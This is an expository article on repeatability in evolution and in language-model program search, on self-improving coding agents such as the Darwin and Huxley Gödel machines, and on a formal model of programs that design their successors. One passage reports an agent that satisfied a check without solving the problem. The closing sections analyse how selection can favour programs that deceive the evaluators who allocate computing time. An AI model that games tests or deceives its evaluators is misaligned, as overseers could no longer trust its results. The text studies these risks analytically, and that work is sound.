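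Citrate users evolve much faster when selected directly for citrate use. Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016) isolated 46 independent mutants this way in as few as 12 to 100 generations. The replays therefore show that history mattered under Lenski's daily routine, but not that the ability is improbable in general, since how rare a result is can depend on the incentive.

### Five mutations in 120 orders

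*Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* explains that earlier mutations can affect later ones only if a mutation's effect depends on which others are present. Geneticists call this dependence epistasis.

In *Darwinian Evolution Can Follow Only Very Few Mutational Paths to Fitter Proteins*, Weinreich, Delaney and colleagues (2006) studied five mutations in the gene for an enzyme that breaks down certain antibiotics. Together, the mutations make bacteria about 100,000 times more resistant to the antibiotic cefotaxime. The researchers made all 32 combinations of the five and measured the resistance each one gave.

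Five mutations can occur in 5! = 120 different orders. Resistance rises at every step in only 18 of these, because four of the mutations do not raise resistance in some combinations. Roy (2009), in *Probing Evolutionary Repeatability*, describes a broader count that lets a population lose a mutation and gain it again. This gives 18 billion possible paths, and resistance rises at every step in 27 of them. Roy found that many more paths become available if some steps may leave resistance unchanged.

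Because the researchers chose the final enzyme in advance, this experiment is evidence about the routes evolution can take to it, but not about whether separate runs would end there. In *Initial Mutations Direct Alternative Pathways of Protein Evolution*, Salverda and colleagues (2011) let separate lines of the enzyme evolve towards cefotaxime resistance without choosing an endpoint. Most lines acquired the same three mutations in the same order, but a few began with a different one. When the researchers restarted evolution from these alternative first mutations, the lines consistently ended on lower fitness peaks. Epistasis caused both the agreement among most runs and the worse outcomes that followed an alternative first mutation.

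The environment also matters. According to *Antibiotics as selectors and accelerators of diversity in the mechanisms of resistance*, a related enzyme could evolve the highest resistance only when two antibiotics were present together.

### When evolution repeats itself

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined replaying "life's tape" from a point in the distant past. He expected a radically different result each time. Ecoffet and colleagues note his controversial conclusion that intelligence like ours would probably not appear again. *Evolution: like any other science it is predictable* takes the opposite view. One of its examples is the rotating motor that drives the tails of swimming microbes. This motor evolved independently in bacteria and in archaea, another major group of single-celled organisms.

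Blount, Lenski and Jonathan Losos reviewed the evidence in *Contingency and Determinism in Evolution* (2018). Some experiments run identical populations side by side, as Lenski's does. Others restart a population from stored samples, and a third kind puts populations with different histories into the same new environment to measure whether their differences shrink.

The review concludes that evolution is surprisingly repeatable among closely related populations, especially in overall performance. Outcomes are more likely to differ the longer the populations have evolved apart. Interactions between mutations could explain this, since each new difference can change which later mutations are useful. So Gould and his critics can both be right, because replaying a few thousand generations of one bacterium is a much smaller test than replaying the history of life.

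Repeatability also depends on what researchers compare. *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution* found that history affected the viruses' genes but not their observable traits. Agreement and dependence on history can also occur in the same experiment. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* reports that separate populations acquired many of the same changes, and that many mutations were useful only after earlier ones.

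### Repeated runs with language models

Some recent search programs have a large language model rewrite computer code, then score the results and ask the model to improve the better ones. An early example is FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) describe in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. One of its best-known results was a record cap set, a large collection of points with no three in a line. According to a survey, *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), only 4 of 140 independent runs found it. At that rate, a team would have a 13% chance of finding it in five runs and would need 80 runs for a 90% chance.

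Final scores vary much less on many other tasks. *ReVEL* (2026) repeated a search for packing rules ten times, and the standard deviation of the gap from the best possible packing was at most 0.16 percentage points. The runs took different routes to results of similar quality. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports three runs on each of three mathematical tasks. On two tasks the standard deviation was about 0.1% of the average score, but on the third it was 3.6%, with scores of 0.937, 0.875 and 0.886. Reporting only the best run on that task would overstate the average by 4%.

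Reporting the best of several runs also favours methods whose results vary more. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so a method with a lower average but more variation can rank first. In *TurboEvolve*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) ran each method five times and gave the best scores in their main table, but they also compared averages. With one of the two language models, their method had the best average on all eight tasks, so its advantage there did not come only from lucky runs.

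Many comparisons rest on a single run of each method. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that improvements of 2 to 3 percentage points, which are common in comparisons of coding agents, are within the variation between single runs. Three runs may not be enough either. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) ran a program called ShinkaEvolve on a circle-packing problem. It reached the best result from an earlier study in all three runs with expert hints in the prompt, but in only one of three without them. If the hints made no difference and four of the six runs were going to succeed anyway, all three runs with hints would succeed by chance one time in five.

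Gideoni and colleagues also tried asking the language model for many separate programs and keeping the best. With the same budget, this matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of nine mathematical problems and won on eight of ten problems in another set. They suggest that ShinkaEvolve may follow a poor path for too long because it builds each program on earlier ones, and that its partial edits may waste part of the budget. The results don't separate these explanations.

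Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, replayed 36 steps in which a search had found a new best program, giving a model the same prompt ten more times for each. The replays almost never produced the same program, but in the median case they reached 76% of the original score. They conclude that the gain in score is broadly reproducible, which seems too generous because a replay can reach most of the original score without improving on the previous program. If the score had risen from 90 to 100, a replay that scored 76 would be worse than the previous program. In one case, which they label a reversion to the parent program, the replays still reached 96% of the original score.

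Separate runs can produce programs that behave increasingly alike without their code becoming more similar. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) evolved programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to crash one another in a simulated computer. In each round, a language model developed a new program to beat the previous champions. The researchers ran this process 96 times from different starting programs and tested the champions against 317 programs written by people. Over the rounds, champions from different runs became more alike in their results against these opponents, while their code stayed as varied as before. The convergence was weak and became visible only when the researchers combined many runs.

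Runs can also agree because they use the same language model. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, asked models to change a program 300 times in a row and accepted every valid change, whatever its quality. In 87% of these chains, more than 93% of the changes returned to a program structure that had already appeared. Ordinary random mutation showed no comparable pattern. If ten searches with the same model arrive at similar code, the model's tendency to repeat certain structures may be part of the reason, and the code may not be especially good.

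The rules for copying programs can affect how similar the runs are. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026) traces programs that solved later tasks back to ancestors that solved earlier ones. The ancestors of a given solution came from the same earlier task in most runs when the researchers built copying into the system, but from several different tasks when programs had to evolve their own way of copying themselves.

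### What one successful run shows

A successful run proves that the search can reach a good candidate, and the designer can test that candidate directly. It is much weaker evidence of how often the search would succeed if repeated. For each result, the table lists the implausible success rates, meaning those that would produce a result that extreme less than 5% of the time.

| Result | Implausible success rates |
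|---|---|
| 1 success in 1 run | below 5% |
| 3 successes in 3 runs | below 37% |
| 10 successes in 10 runs | below 74% |
| 0 successes in 10 runs | above 26% |

If a designer considers every success rate equally likely beforehand, the chance that a second run succeeds after one success is 2/3. The same mathematics gives a 2/3 chance of drawing red from Pólya's urn after one red draw. The figure holds only if the designer counts every run, so it doesn't apply to a success that someone picked out of 140 attempts.

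How much the spread matters depends on what the designer needs. Someone who wants a single mathematical construction can run the search many times and keep the best result, so disagreement between runs may even help. If most of the variation arises early, as it does in the urn, several short runs followed by a longer one from the best start may work better than one long run, provided that early scores predict later ones. Someone who has to know in advance what a system will become can't discard the unwanted runs, and needs to know how varied the runs are.

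Ecoffet and colleagues propose finding out when a search's outcome was decided by running the search for a fixed time, then splitting it into copies that continue with different random choices. Urns that share their first ten draws end up with, on average, a sixth of the variance of urns that were separate from the start. If copies of a real search agree but separate searches don't, the important events probably happened before the split. Splitting the search at several points would narrow down when they happened, much as Blount and colleagues did with frozen bacteria.

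This requires saving the full state of the search as it runs. *AgentGA* (2026) notes that its language-model calls and evolutionary steps don't use fixed random seeds, so nobody can recreate a run from a seed. The designer should also start some runs from different programs and use different language models, to check that any agreement doesn't come from a shared starting program or model. Runs that share a faulty proxy can all agree on a candidate that misses the target.

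## Choosing self-improving agents by their current scores

A program that writes code can also rewrite its own code. If it does this many times, someone has to choose which version produces the next one. The search depends on how good that version's descendants will be, but the obvious choice, the version with the highest score on a coding test, is based on how well it codes now.

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will raise its expected utility. Such proofs are infeasible in practice. Nobody can prove, for instance, that a new search tool will help a language model fix bugs. Recent systems therefore try a change and measure the result.

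*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026) distinguishes changes to a language model's parameters from changes to its *scaffold*, the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the model. Scaffold changes are usually faster and easier to reverse. The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors change only the scaffold.

### An archive of agents that edit themselves

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, begin with one simple coding agent that can run commands and edit files. Each of 80 rounds adds at most one new agent:

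1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate language model reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed, and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes this change to its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 coding tasks, and 50 more if it does well enough. On one benchmark, the strongest agents attempt another 140.
5. The child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

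If an agent has solved a share α of its tasks and has n working children, its chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves 30% and has no children gets 0.12, so the weaker agent is slightly more likely to be the next parent. Every agent with less than a perfect score has some chance of becoming a parent.

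The design assumes that an agent that is better at coding is also better at improving itself. This assumption is plausible because editing an agent's code is a coding task, and it lets one score measure both abilities.

The researchers used the benchmarks SWE-bench, in which agents fix reported problems in real Python projects, and Polyglot, in which they complete programming tasks in several languages. On SWE-bench, the starting agent solved 20.0% of the tasks and the best later agent solved 50.0%. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the corresponding scores were 14.2% and 30.7%. Among other changes, the agents replaced an editor that could only rewrite whole files with one that changes single passages, and began making several attempts at a task and picking the best. Two of the final SWE-bench agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents, so the archive did preserve stepping stones.

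The model that proposed improvements could see the benchmark's hidden tests, so it might have suggested hard-coded answers. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and code changes and found no sign of this. In a separate case study on hallucination, however, one agent satisfied a check without solving the problem.

They also ran reduced versions of the system. These scores come from subsets of the two benchmarks:

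| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent does all the editing | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, so the latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| The highest scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

Without the archive, one bad edit handicaps every later agent, and the search made almost no progress. Always choosing the highest scorer also lowered scores by about ten points on SWE-bench and eight on Polyglot, which fits the earlier results on deceptive measures. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so ordinary variation between runs probably doesn't explain gaps of this size. The SWE-bench comparison is weaker because the stability check covered only Polyglot, and a run of the full system cost about $22,000 and took two weeks.

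The version in which the starting agent did all the editing still achieved well over half of the full system's gain on both benchmarks, so much of the progress didn't require better editors. But the full system did better, and 51.3% of the agents it generated on SWE-bench could still edit code, against 32.5% with the starting agent as editor. Agents selected for coding were therefore better editors, on average, than the agent they came from. The rule for choosing parents also assumes that a higher score identifies the better editor within the archive, and these results don't show that.

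### When the lower scorer has the better lineage

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, test this assumption. They call an agent's capacity to produce good descendants its *metaproductivity*. Clade, a term the paper takes from the biologist Julian Huxley, is another word for a lineage, and the *clade metaproductivity* of agent a is the expected score of the best agent in its lineage when the search ends:

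CMP(a) = E[max U(a′)]

Here U is the share of tasks an agent solves, and the maximum runs over agent a and all its descendants. The formula assumes that the search selects the highest-scoring agent in the lineage at the end.

Nobody can observe this number in the middle of a search, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates it by adding up every test that anyone in the lineage has taken:

estimated CMP = tests passed in the lineage / all tests taken in the lineage

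Suppose two agents and their children have each attempted 20 tasks:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Own result | 12 of 20 (60%) | 9 of 20 (45%) |
| Children's results | 10, 9 and 11 of 20 | 12, 13 and 14 of 20 |
| Whole lineage | 42 of 80 (52.5%) | 48 of 80 (60%) |
| Best descendant so far | 55% | 70% |

Agent A might lead because of a long prompt full of special cases, which almost any edit disturbs. Agent B might have split its code into small tools that are easy to extend. Since both have three children, the Darwin machine's rule would pick A over B about two times in three.

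The Huxley machine chooses by *Thompson sampling*, a standard way of balancing options known to succeed against uncertain ones. For each agent, the program draws a random number from a beta distribution, which describes the plausible success rates given the passes and failures of the agent's lineage. The agent with the highest draw becomes the parent. Between A and B, the program picks B 83% of the time. As the budget runs out, the program multiplies the counts of passes and failures by the total budget divided by the remaining budget, which makes the draws less random. With a quarter of the budget left, it would pick B about 97% of the time.

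The estimate is an average, while the definition uses a maximum. Suppose one child passes 90% of its tests and four others each pass 20%. If each child takes 20 tests, their pooled rate is only 34%. The machine partly corrects this by giving more tests to agents that are doing well. If the strong child took 60 tests and each weak one took 5, the pooled rate would be 72.5%.

The Darwin machine tests each child in fixed batches, so a child that fails nine tasks in a row is still tested on a tenth. The Huxley machine assigns one task at a time and can switch to another agent after any result. It creates a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. This allows about 16 agents after 100 tests and 55 after 800.

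Judging self-modifications by their later results is an older idea. Wang and colleagues cite the success-story algorithm of the 1990s, which undid a series of changes if the program had not gained reward faster since making them than before. Harris's lineage measure uses the same idea.

### How well each score predicted the descendants

To compare the two kinds of score, Wang and colleagues recorded the best score among each agent's descendants in the finished family trees of three systems. They then measured how closely that score correlated with the one each system uses to choose parents. The third system, SICA, is an earlier self-improving coding agent that always edits its best version so far.

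A lineage's pass rate includes the results of its best member, so using it to predict those results would be partly circular. To prevent this, the researchers left out each agent's own results and the whole branch that contained its best descendant. In the example, the prediction for B leaves out B's own 9 passes and the child with 14 passes, whose 70% pass rate is the result to predict. The other two children passed 25 of 40 tests, so the prediction is 62.5%. For A, the prediction is 47.5% and the result is 55%. The predictions correctly rank B above A, although A's own score is higher.

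| Score used as predictor | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own score (Darwin) | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| Agent's own score (SICA) | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Rest of the lineage (Huxley) | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

The SWE-bench figures come from a subset of 60 tasks. The weighted columns give more weight to agents whose predictions are based on more tests. The lineage score predicts better in every column, though its unweighted lead on SWE-bench is small.

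In the simple model with normal distributions, the correlation equals the share of the possible gain that selection achieves. If the same holds here, choosing parents by their own scores would capture about a quarter to a half of the possible gain in metaproductivity.

The comparison has several weaknesses. Each row comes from a different family tree. The Darwin and SICA rows both use an agent's own score as the predictor, but their weighted SWE-bench correlations differ by 0.16, so the trees affect the result. Computing both predictors on the same tree would be a fairer test. An agent and its ancestors often share the same best descendant, so the data contain fewer independent cases than there are agents. An agent with only one child has no results left once the researchers remove the best branch, so the lineage score can't be tested on it.

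The correlations also use the finished tree, in which a lineage may have hundreds of test results. But when the search chooses a parent, many agents have few or no descendants, and a new agent's lineage score is just its own score. The figures show that lineages differ in a lasting way, since some branches help predict the success of others, but it is less clear how much this helps during the search.

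### Two tasks in sixty

All three systems started from the same agent, which solved 40% of the SWE-bench subset, and had a budget of 800 tests. The Huxley machine's final agent solved 56.7% (34 of 60 tasks), the Darwin machine's 53.3% (32) and SICA's 50.0% (30). SICA hit repeated errors after 360 tests, so it didn't use the rest of its budget. On Polyglot the scores were 30.5%, 27.1% and 25.4%, which fit 18, 16 and 15 tasks out of 59.

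Such gaps could easily arise by chance. If two equally good agents each had a 55% chance of solving every task, their scores would differ by at least two tasks out of 60 nearly 80% of the time. Real tasks vary in difficulty, which makes chance differences smaller, but a gap of two would still be common. The search also used the same tasks to find its best agent, and the top score in a search tends to include some luck.

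The saving in computing time is much larger. On SWE-bench, the Huxley machine needed 517 processor-hours and the Darwin machine needed 1,231. On Polyglot, the Huxley machine needed 347 and the Darwin machine needed 2,385. Some of the saving comes from starting a new job whenever a processor becomes free, which is unrelated to how the Huxley machine ranks parents.

Wang and colleagues also ran a larger search on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a version checked by people, where the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. They then tested the resulting agent on 207 tasks from a related benchmark that the search had never used. It solved 83 (40.1%), while its starting agent solved 72. This result is better evidence of real improvement than scores on the small subsets, but the experiment didn't compare ways of choosing parents. SWE-agent, a leading system designed by people, solved 82 with the same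 language model, so the paper's claim of human-level agent design means a near tie on this benchmark. Because models may have seen SWE-bench tasks in training, the researchers also used newer tasks, where their agent scored 27.0% and the previous leader scored 24.7%.

The paper also gives a theoretical reason to consider lineages. Its theorem states that a program with access to every agent's exact clade metaproductivity could act as a Gödel machine. The theorem covers a version of the machine that compares a parent with its child and keeps one. Every later agent descends from the one it keeps, so the expected final score is that agent's clade metaproductivity. The best choice is therefore the agent with the higher value.

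This argument makes the strong assumptions that only the final agent's benchmark score matters, that the tests are repeatable, that every edit uses the same resources, and that proofs use none. Damage done during the search doesn't count, and neither does anything the benchmark leaves out. The theorem is also about exact metaproductivity and doesn't show that a lineage's pass rate comes close to it. Even a perfect estimate of metaproductivity would only predict future scores on the benchmark, which is a proxy too.

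### Letting agents change how they improve

In the Darwin machine, the step that diagnoses failures and proposes improvements stays fixed, and its instructions are specific to coding. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Hyperagents* that outside coding, an agent's skill at its task is no longer tied to its skill at improving itself. For example, an agent that gets better at writing poetry doesn't thereby get better at editing its own program.

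A *hyperagent* is a single program made up of a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which edits the whole program, including itself. The rule for choosing parents still uses their current scores and numbers of children. In the main experiments, the agents can't change this rule or how the researchers evaluate them, though the paper suggests allowing both in future.

The researchers ran each method five times. One task was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The other was to write reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives median scores on tasks kept out of the search:

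| Method | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin machine with instructions rewritten by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents, with the meta agent fixed | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |

Hyperagents significantly outperformed the original Darwin machine and both reduced versions, but not the Darwin machine with rewritten instructions. This suggests that an editable meta agent can replace instructions hand-written for each task, but doesn't clearly improve on them. The gain in paper review is also exaggerated because the starting agent scored zero for answering in the wrong format, so some of the early progress was just learning the right one. On the full Polyglot benchmark, hyperagents rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the Darwin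 machine's.

Zhang and colleagues then directly measured the ability to improve. They gave a fixed meta agent 50 rounds to produce better task agents for an unfamiliar job, which was grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, and recorded the gain in test score. They chose which hyperagents to transfer from the earlier runs using a kind of lineage score, based on how much each hyperagent's descendants had improved on it, with less weight given to distant descendants.

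The starting meta agent and the agents from the customised Darwin runs both achieved a median gain of 0.0, while the transferred hyperagents achieved 0.630. In a further control, transferring only the meta agent, which makes the edits, gave a gain of 0.620, while transferring only the task agent gave 0.100. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from the meta agent. The evolved meta agents had added records of past scores and a memory for lessons. In one note, a meta agent recorded that a version was accurate but rejected too many papers, and suggested combining it with a more balanced one.

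This is stronger evidence that agents can learn to improve than a rising benchmark score would be, because it measures improvement directly. But the starting agents again scored zero because of their answer format, so much of the gain may come from getting the format right quickly. The advantage also shrank with more time. When the agents could keep editing their meta agents for 200 rounds, those with transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 and those starting from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant.

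### Giving each edit better evidence

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, keep the Huxley machine's way of choosing parents and change what an agent sees when it edits itself. In the earlier coding systems, each edit typically responds to a record of one failed task. One failure may have many causes, some of them peculiar to that task. The Mendel machine adds two kinds of comparison to this basic edit:

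- In a *reaction-norm mutation*, the agent looks at its own attempts at two different tasks, at least one of which it failed, and searches for a common weakness.
- In a *cross-lineage hybridization*, the agent compares its attempt at a task with that of an agent from another lineage, ideally one that succeeded. It adapts the other agent's approach and doesn't copy its code.

Both use records already in the archive, so they need no extra tests. The machine also favours tasks that some agent has already failed, so different lineages are more likely to have attempted the same tasks.

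Suppose a task depends on five parts of an agent's code, one of which is faulty. An agent that picks a part at random has a one in five chance of finding the fault. If the same fault caused a failure on another task, and the two tasks share only two parts, comparing the failures raises the chance to one in two. If the failures had different causes, the comparison could lead the agent to the wrong parts. Liu and colleagues prove that comparing failures helps in a simplified model where the comparisons are sound. In their simulations, the Mendel machine beat the others whenever comparison made a successful repair more likely. When they set that advantage to zero, it performed like the Huxley machine. The simulations show the benefit of better evidence, but they assume that comparisons provide it.

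The experiments with real agents gave both machines the same starting agent, language model, 200 tests and 24 edits:

| | SWE-bench subset | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 68.3% | 50.8% |
| Huxley machine | 73.3% | 77.9% |
| Mendel machine | 78.3% | 93.2% |
| Mendel machine without reaction-norm mutation | – | 79.7% |
| Mendel machine without cross-lineage hybridization | – | 74.6% |

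The two machines used similar amounts of time and computation per step, so a larger budget doesn't explain the difference. On SWE-bench the gap is three tasks out of 60, which could be due to chance. The gap on Polyglot is much larger, but removing either kind of comparison lowers the score to about the Huxley machine's level or below. The two kinds may work only in combination, or the full system may have had a lucky run. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they had the resources for only a few independent runs. Because both machines choose parents by lineage, comparing them doesn't show whether lineage is a better guide than an agent's own score.

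The agents that had evolved on Polyglot were also tested on other benchmarks without further changes. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks, the starting agent solved 16.7%, the Mendel machine's agent 26.7% and the Huxley machine's agent only 13.3%. On tasks in several programming languages, the starting agent scored 41.7%, the Mendel machine's agent 55.0% and the Huxley machine's agent 43.3%. The Huxley machine had raised its agent's Polyglot score by 27 points, but almost none of that gain carried over to the other benchmarks.

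## When selection among self-designing programs converges

All of these searches stopped after a limited number of edits. Harris models what would happen if programs went on designing their successors forever. Program m proposes program n as its successor with probability Q_nm. People can't choose what a program proposes, but they decide how much computing time its successors get, and this amount is the program's fitness, f_m. The quantity of program n at the next step is then

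y_n(t + 1) = Σ_m Q_nm f_m y_m(t)

Suppose a program has a fitness of 2 and proposes one successor with probability 0.75 and another with probability 0.25. One unit of the program turns into 1.5 units of the first successor and 0.5 of the second.

Biological mutations are small and roughly reversible, so a population can settle into a steady mixture of types. But a program may redesign itself completely in one step and never return to an earlier design. Harris therefore places the programs on an endless tree, in which each program can appear at only one step and even a copy counts as a new program.

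Fitness does not have to rise on such a tree. Suppose every program designs exactly one successor, and the fitness values along this line are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. Each program is the whole population at its step, so there is no variation for selection to act on, and mean fitness falls towards zero. In the Price equation, the selection term would be zero and the entire change would come from the difference between parents and offspring. Designing a weaker successor could still be useful if that successor leads to a better one later.

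### How fast a lineage grows in the long run

Two branches start with one unit each. The first has a fitness of 1.5 for one step and 1.0 from then on. The second has a fitness of 0.5 for one step and 1.2 from then on.

| Steps | Size of first branch | Size of second branch | Second branch's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 25% |
| 4 | 1.50 | 0.86 | 37% |
| 7 | 1.50 | 1.49 | 49.9% |
| 8 | 1.50 | 1.79 | 54% |
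| 20 | 1.50 | 15.97 | 91% |

The first branch leads for seven steps, and the second overtakes it at the eighth. Harris measures this kind of long-run success by the *lineage exponent*. If one unit of program n has grown into a lineage of size Z_n(s) after s steps, its exponent is

g_n = lim Z_n(s)^(1/s) as s → ∞

Each step multiplies a lineage's size by the average fitness of its members, so the lineage's exponent is the geometric mean of those averages over time. The exponents here are 1.0 and 1.2, because the effect of the first step fades as s grows.

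In a population of two lineages with different exponents, the one with the higher exponent eventually takes over. Equal exponents don't guarantee that both survive. A lineage with a constant fitness of 1 keeps its size, while one with a fitness of t/(t + 1) at step t shrinks in proportion to 1/t and dies out, although both have an exponent of 1. Some lineages have no exponent because they alternate between ever longer periods of fast and slow growth. Harris uses upper and lower limits for these.

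A descendant's exponent can't be higher than its ancestor's, since the ancestor's lineage includes the descendant's. When all the exponents exist, any branch whose exponent drops below that of the original program is bound to die out, however well it is doing at the time.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine also evaluates an agent by its descendants, but it estimates metaproductivity from tests already taken, whereas the lineage exponent depends on the entire future. Someone who compared the sizes of the two branches after seven steps would have picked the wrong one.

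Biologists call a similar effect "survival of the flattest". A type on a narrow fitness peak loses many offspring to harmful mutations, while a type on a broad, lower peak loses few. Harris gives a formula for the long-run growth rate when both the peak and the mutations follow normal distributions. In two dimensions, a peak of height 2 that is as wide as a typical mutation yields a growth rate of 0.76. A peak half as high but ten times as wide yields 0.90, so the population on the lower peak outcompetes the one on the higher peak. Experiments with viruses have confirmed the effect.

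### A chance of an equally fit child

Harris's first condition, *η-preservation*, is that every program has at least some fixed chance η of producing a child at least as fit as itself. In symbols, for every program n,

Σ Q_mn ≥ η, summed over all successors m with f_m ≥ f_n

A program can meet this condition by proposing a copy of itself with probability η. Let f* be the highest fitness among reachable programs, or the level they approach if none attains it. The geometric mean of the population's average fitness is then at least ηf* in the long run.

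The floor follows from counting only the descendants of a reachable program n that arise without a drop in fitness from parent to offspring at any step. They all have a fitness of at least f_n, and at least a fraction η of their offspring also qualify. This part of the lineage therefore grows by a factor of at least ηf_n per step, and n can be chosen so that f_n is arbitrarily close to f*.

The guarantee is weak when η is small. If η is 0.1, long-run growth may be only a tenth of the best reachable fitness. Average fitness can also keep fluctuating. In one of Harris's examples, a main line of programs with fitness 1 keeps producing side branches, whose fitness alternates between zero and a positive value b. If η and b are both 0.5, the population's average fitness ends up switching between 0.4 and 0.625 forever. The geometric mean of these is 0.5, the lowest long-run growth the guarantee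 allows.

### A chance of a locked copy

The second condition, *η-locking*, is stronger. Every program n must have a chance of at least η of producing a *locked copy*, which has the same fitness f_n and produces only further locked copies of itself. If f* is finite, average fitness then converges to f*:

Σ_n x_n(t) f_n → f* as t → ∞

Here x_n(t) is program n's share of the population. Almost the whole population also ends up with a fitness close to f*.

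Suppose f* is 2, η is 0.1, and the threshold is 1.9, slightly below f*. The proof compares locked programs with a fitness above 1.9 to all other programs.

1. In the second group, a program with a fitness of 1.9 or less adds at most 1.9 units to the next generation per unit of itself.
2. An unlocked program with a fitness above 1.9 also belongs to the second group. But at least a tenth of its offspring are locked copies, which join the first group, so it adds at most 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 units to the second.
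3. The second group as a whole therefore grows by a factor of at most 1.9 per step.
4. Some reachable program has a fitness above 1.9, say 1.95. Its locked copies belong to the first group and grow by a factor of 1.95 per step.
5. The first group eventually takes over, so average fitness ends up at 1.9 or higher.

The same argument works for any threshold between (1 − η)f* and f*, so average fitness must approach f* itself.

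Harris does not say how long this takes. If locked programs start as a thousandth of the population and grow by a factor of 1.95 per step, while everything else grows by a factor of 1.9, they need about 266 steps to reach half the population. Finding those programs could take far longer.

Convergence also means that locked programs, which no longer redesign themselves, take over. In the model the search continues, because unlocked programs can still find better designs however small their share becomes. But a real system runs a whole number of programs, so if it runs 10,000 and the unlocked share falls below one in 10,000, there will often be none left to search. A designer could avoid this by reserving some computing time for unlocked programs, just as an archive of agents keeps giving weaker ones a chance to reproduce.

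The model also defines "reachable" broadly. A program counts as reachable even if it has a one-in-a-trillion chance of being produced, because the model tracks exact proportions and gives it a tiny share. An actual run would almost certainly never produce it. Separate runs could therefore settle at different levels, as in other path-dependent searches, even though the theorem gives one value of f*.

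The theorem also assumes that fitness has an upper limit. Suppose each program puts a tenth of its offspring into locked copies, a tenth into a much fitter successor and the rest into programs with zero fitness. If fitness rises fast enough from each successor to the next, the newest program's offspring always outnumber everything that came before. Average fitness then grows without limit, yet about 80% of the population has zero fitness at every step. Harris leaves open whether average fitness could also repeatedly fall back to low levels in such cases.

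### From maximum fitness to usefulness

A population at maximum fitness may still be of little use. Harris adds up the utility of the individual programs and writes μ(f) for the average utility of programs with fitness f. If η-locking holds, fitness is bounded, and μ is bounded and continuous, expected utility converges to μ(f*), where f* is the maximum fitness.

Expected utility at maximum fitness may be low. Suppose fitness runs from 0 to 2 and expected utility is μ(f) = f(2 − f). A population in which every program has a fitness of 0.5 has an expected utility of 0.75, and one at a fitness of 1 has the maximum of 1. Selection continues to a fitness of 2, where expected utility is 0, because the theorem guarantees convergence to maximum fitness regardless of utility.

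It also assumes the curve stays the same. If later programs get the same scores by other means, such as memorising answers, μ(f) falls even though f doesn't change. A usefulness curve measured early on would then be wrong.

Rare catastrophes can make the result fail even when nearly every program is near f*. Suppose one program in a million does 1 billion units of harm and each of the others does 1 unit of good. The average utility is then about −999. If harm is bounded, selection eventually makes such programs too rare to affect the average much, but if it is unbounded, they may never become rare enough. In Harris's example, U = log f, a single program with zero fitness has a utility of minus infinity. The theorem also describes only the population's utility in the limit, not any damage done before then.

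If fitness is unbounded, the population may have no single level to approach. In the example where 80% of programs always have zero fitness, average utility depends mostly on what those programs do.

### Selection for deceiving evaluators

Harris next supposes that fitness has two parts, f = f_C + f_D, where f_C comes from real capability and f_D from misleading the people who hand out computing time. Programs inherit and change the two parts independently. Under η-locking and bounded fitness, both parts converge to their highest reachable values, because total fitness can reach its maximum only if both do.

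Suppose capability can contribute up to 5 to fitness and deception up to 2. Average fitness approaches 7, so the average contribution from deception must approach 2. Better evaluators might cut the possible gain from deception to 0.2, but the population would still converge, more slowly, to the most successful deception available. Among equally capable locked programs, deceivers that begin as a thousandth of the population reach half in about 21 steps if deception adds 2, and in about 176 if it adds 0.2.

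The outcome depends on the assumption that deception does not reduce capability. If deceptive programs had at most 4.5 points of capability and gained 0.2 from deception, they would lose to honest programs with 5. Deceptive programs would also lose if evaluators caught deception often enough that it lowered fitness on average. The proposition shows that selection favours deception when deception raises fitness, but gives no reason to think that it usually does.

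### Replacing human judgement with a test

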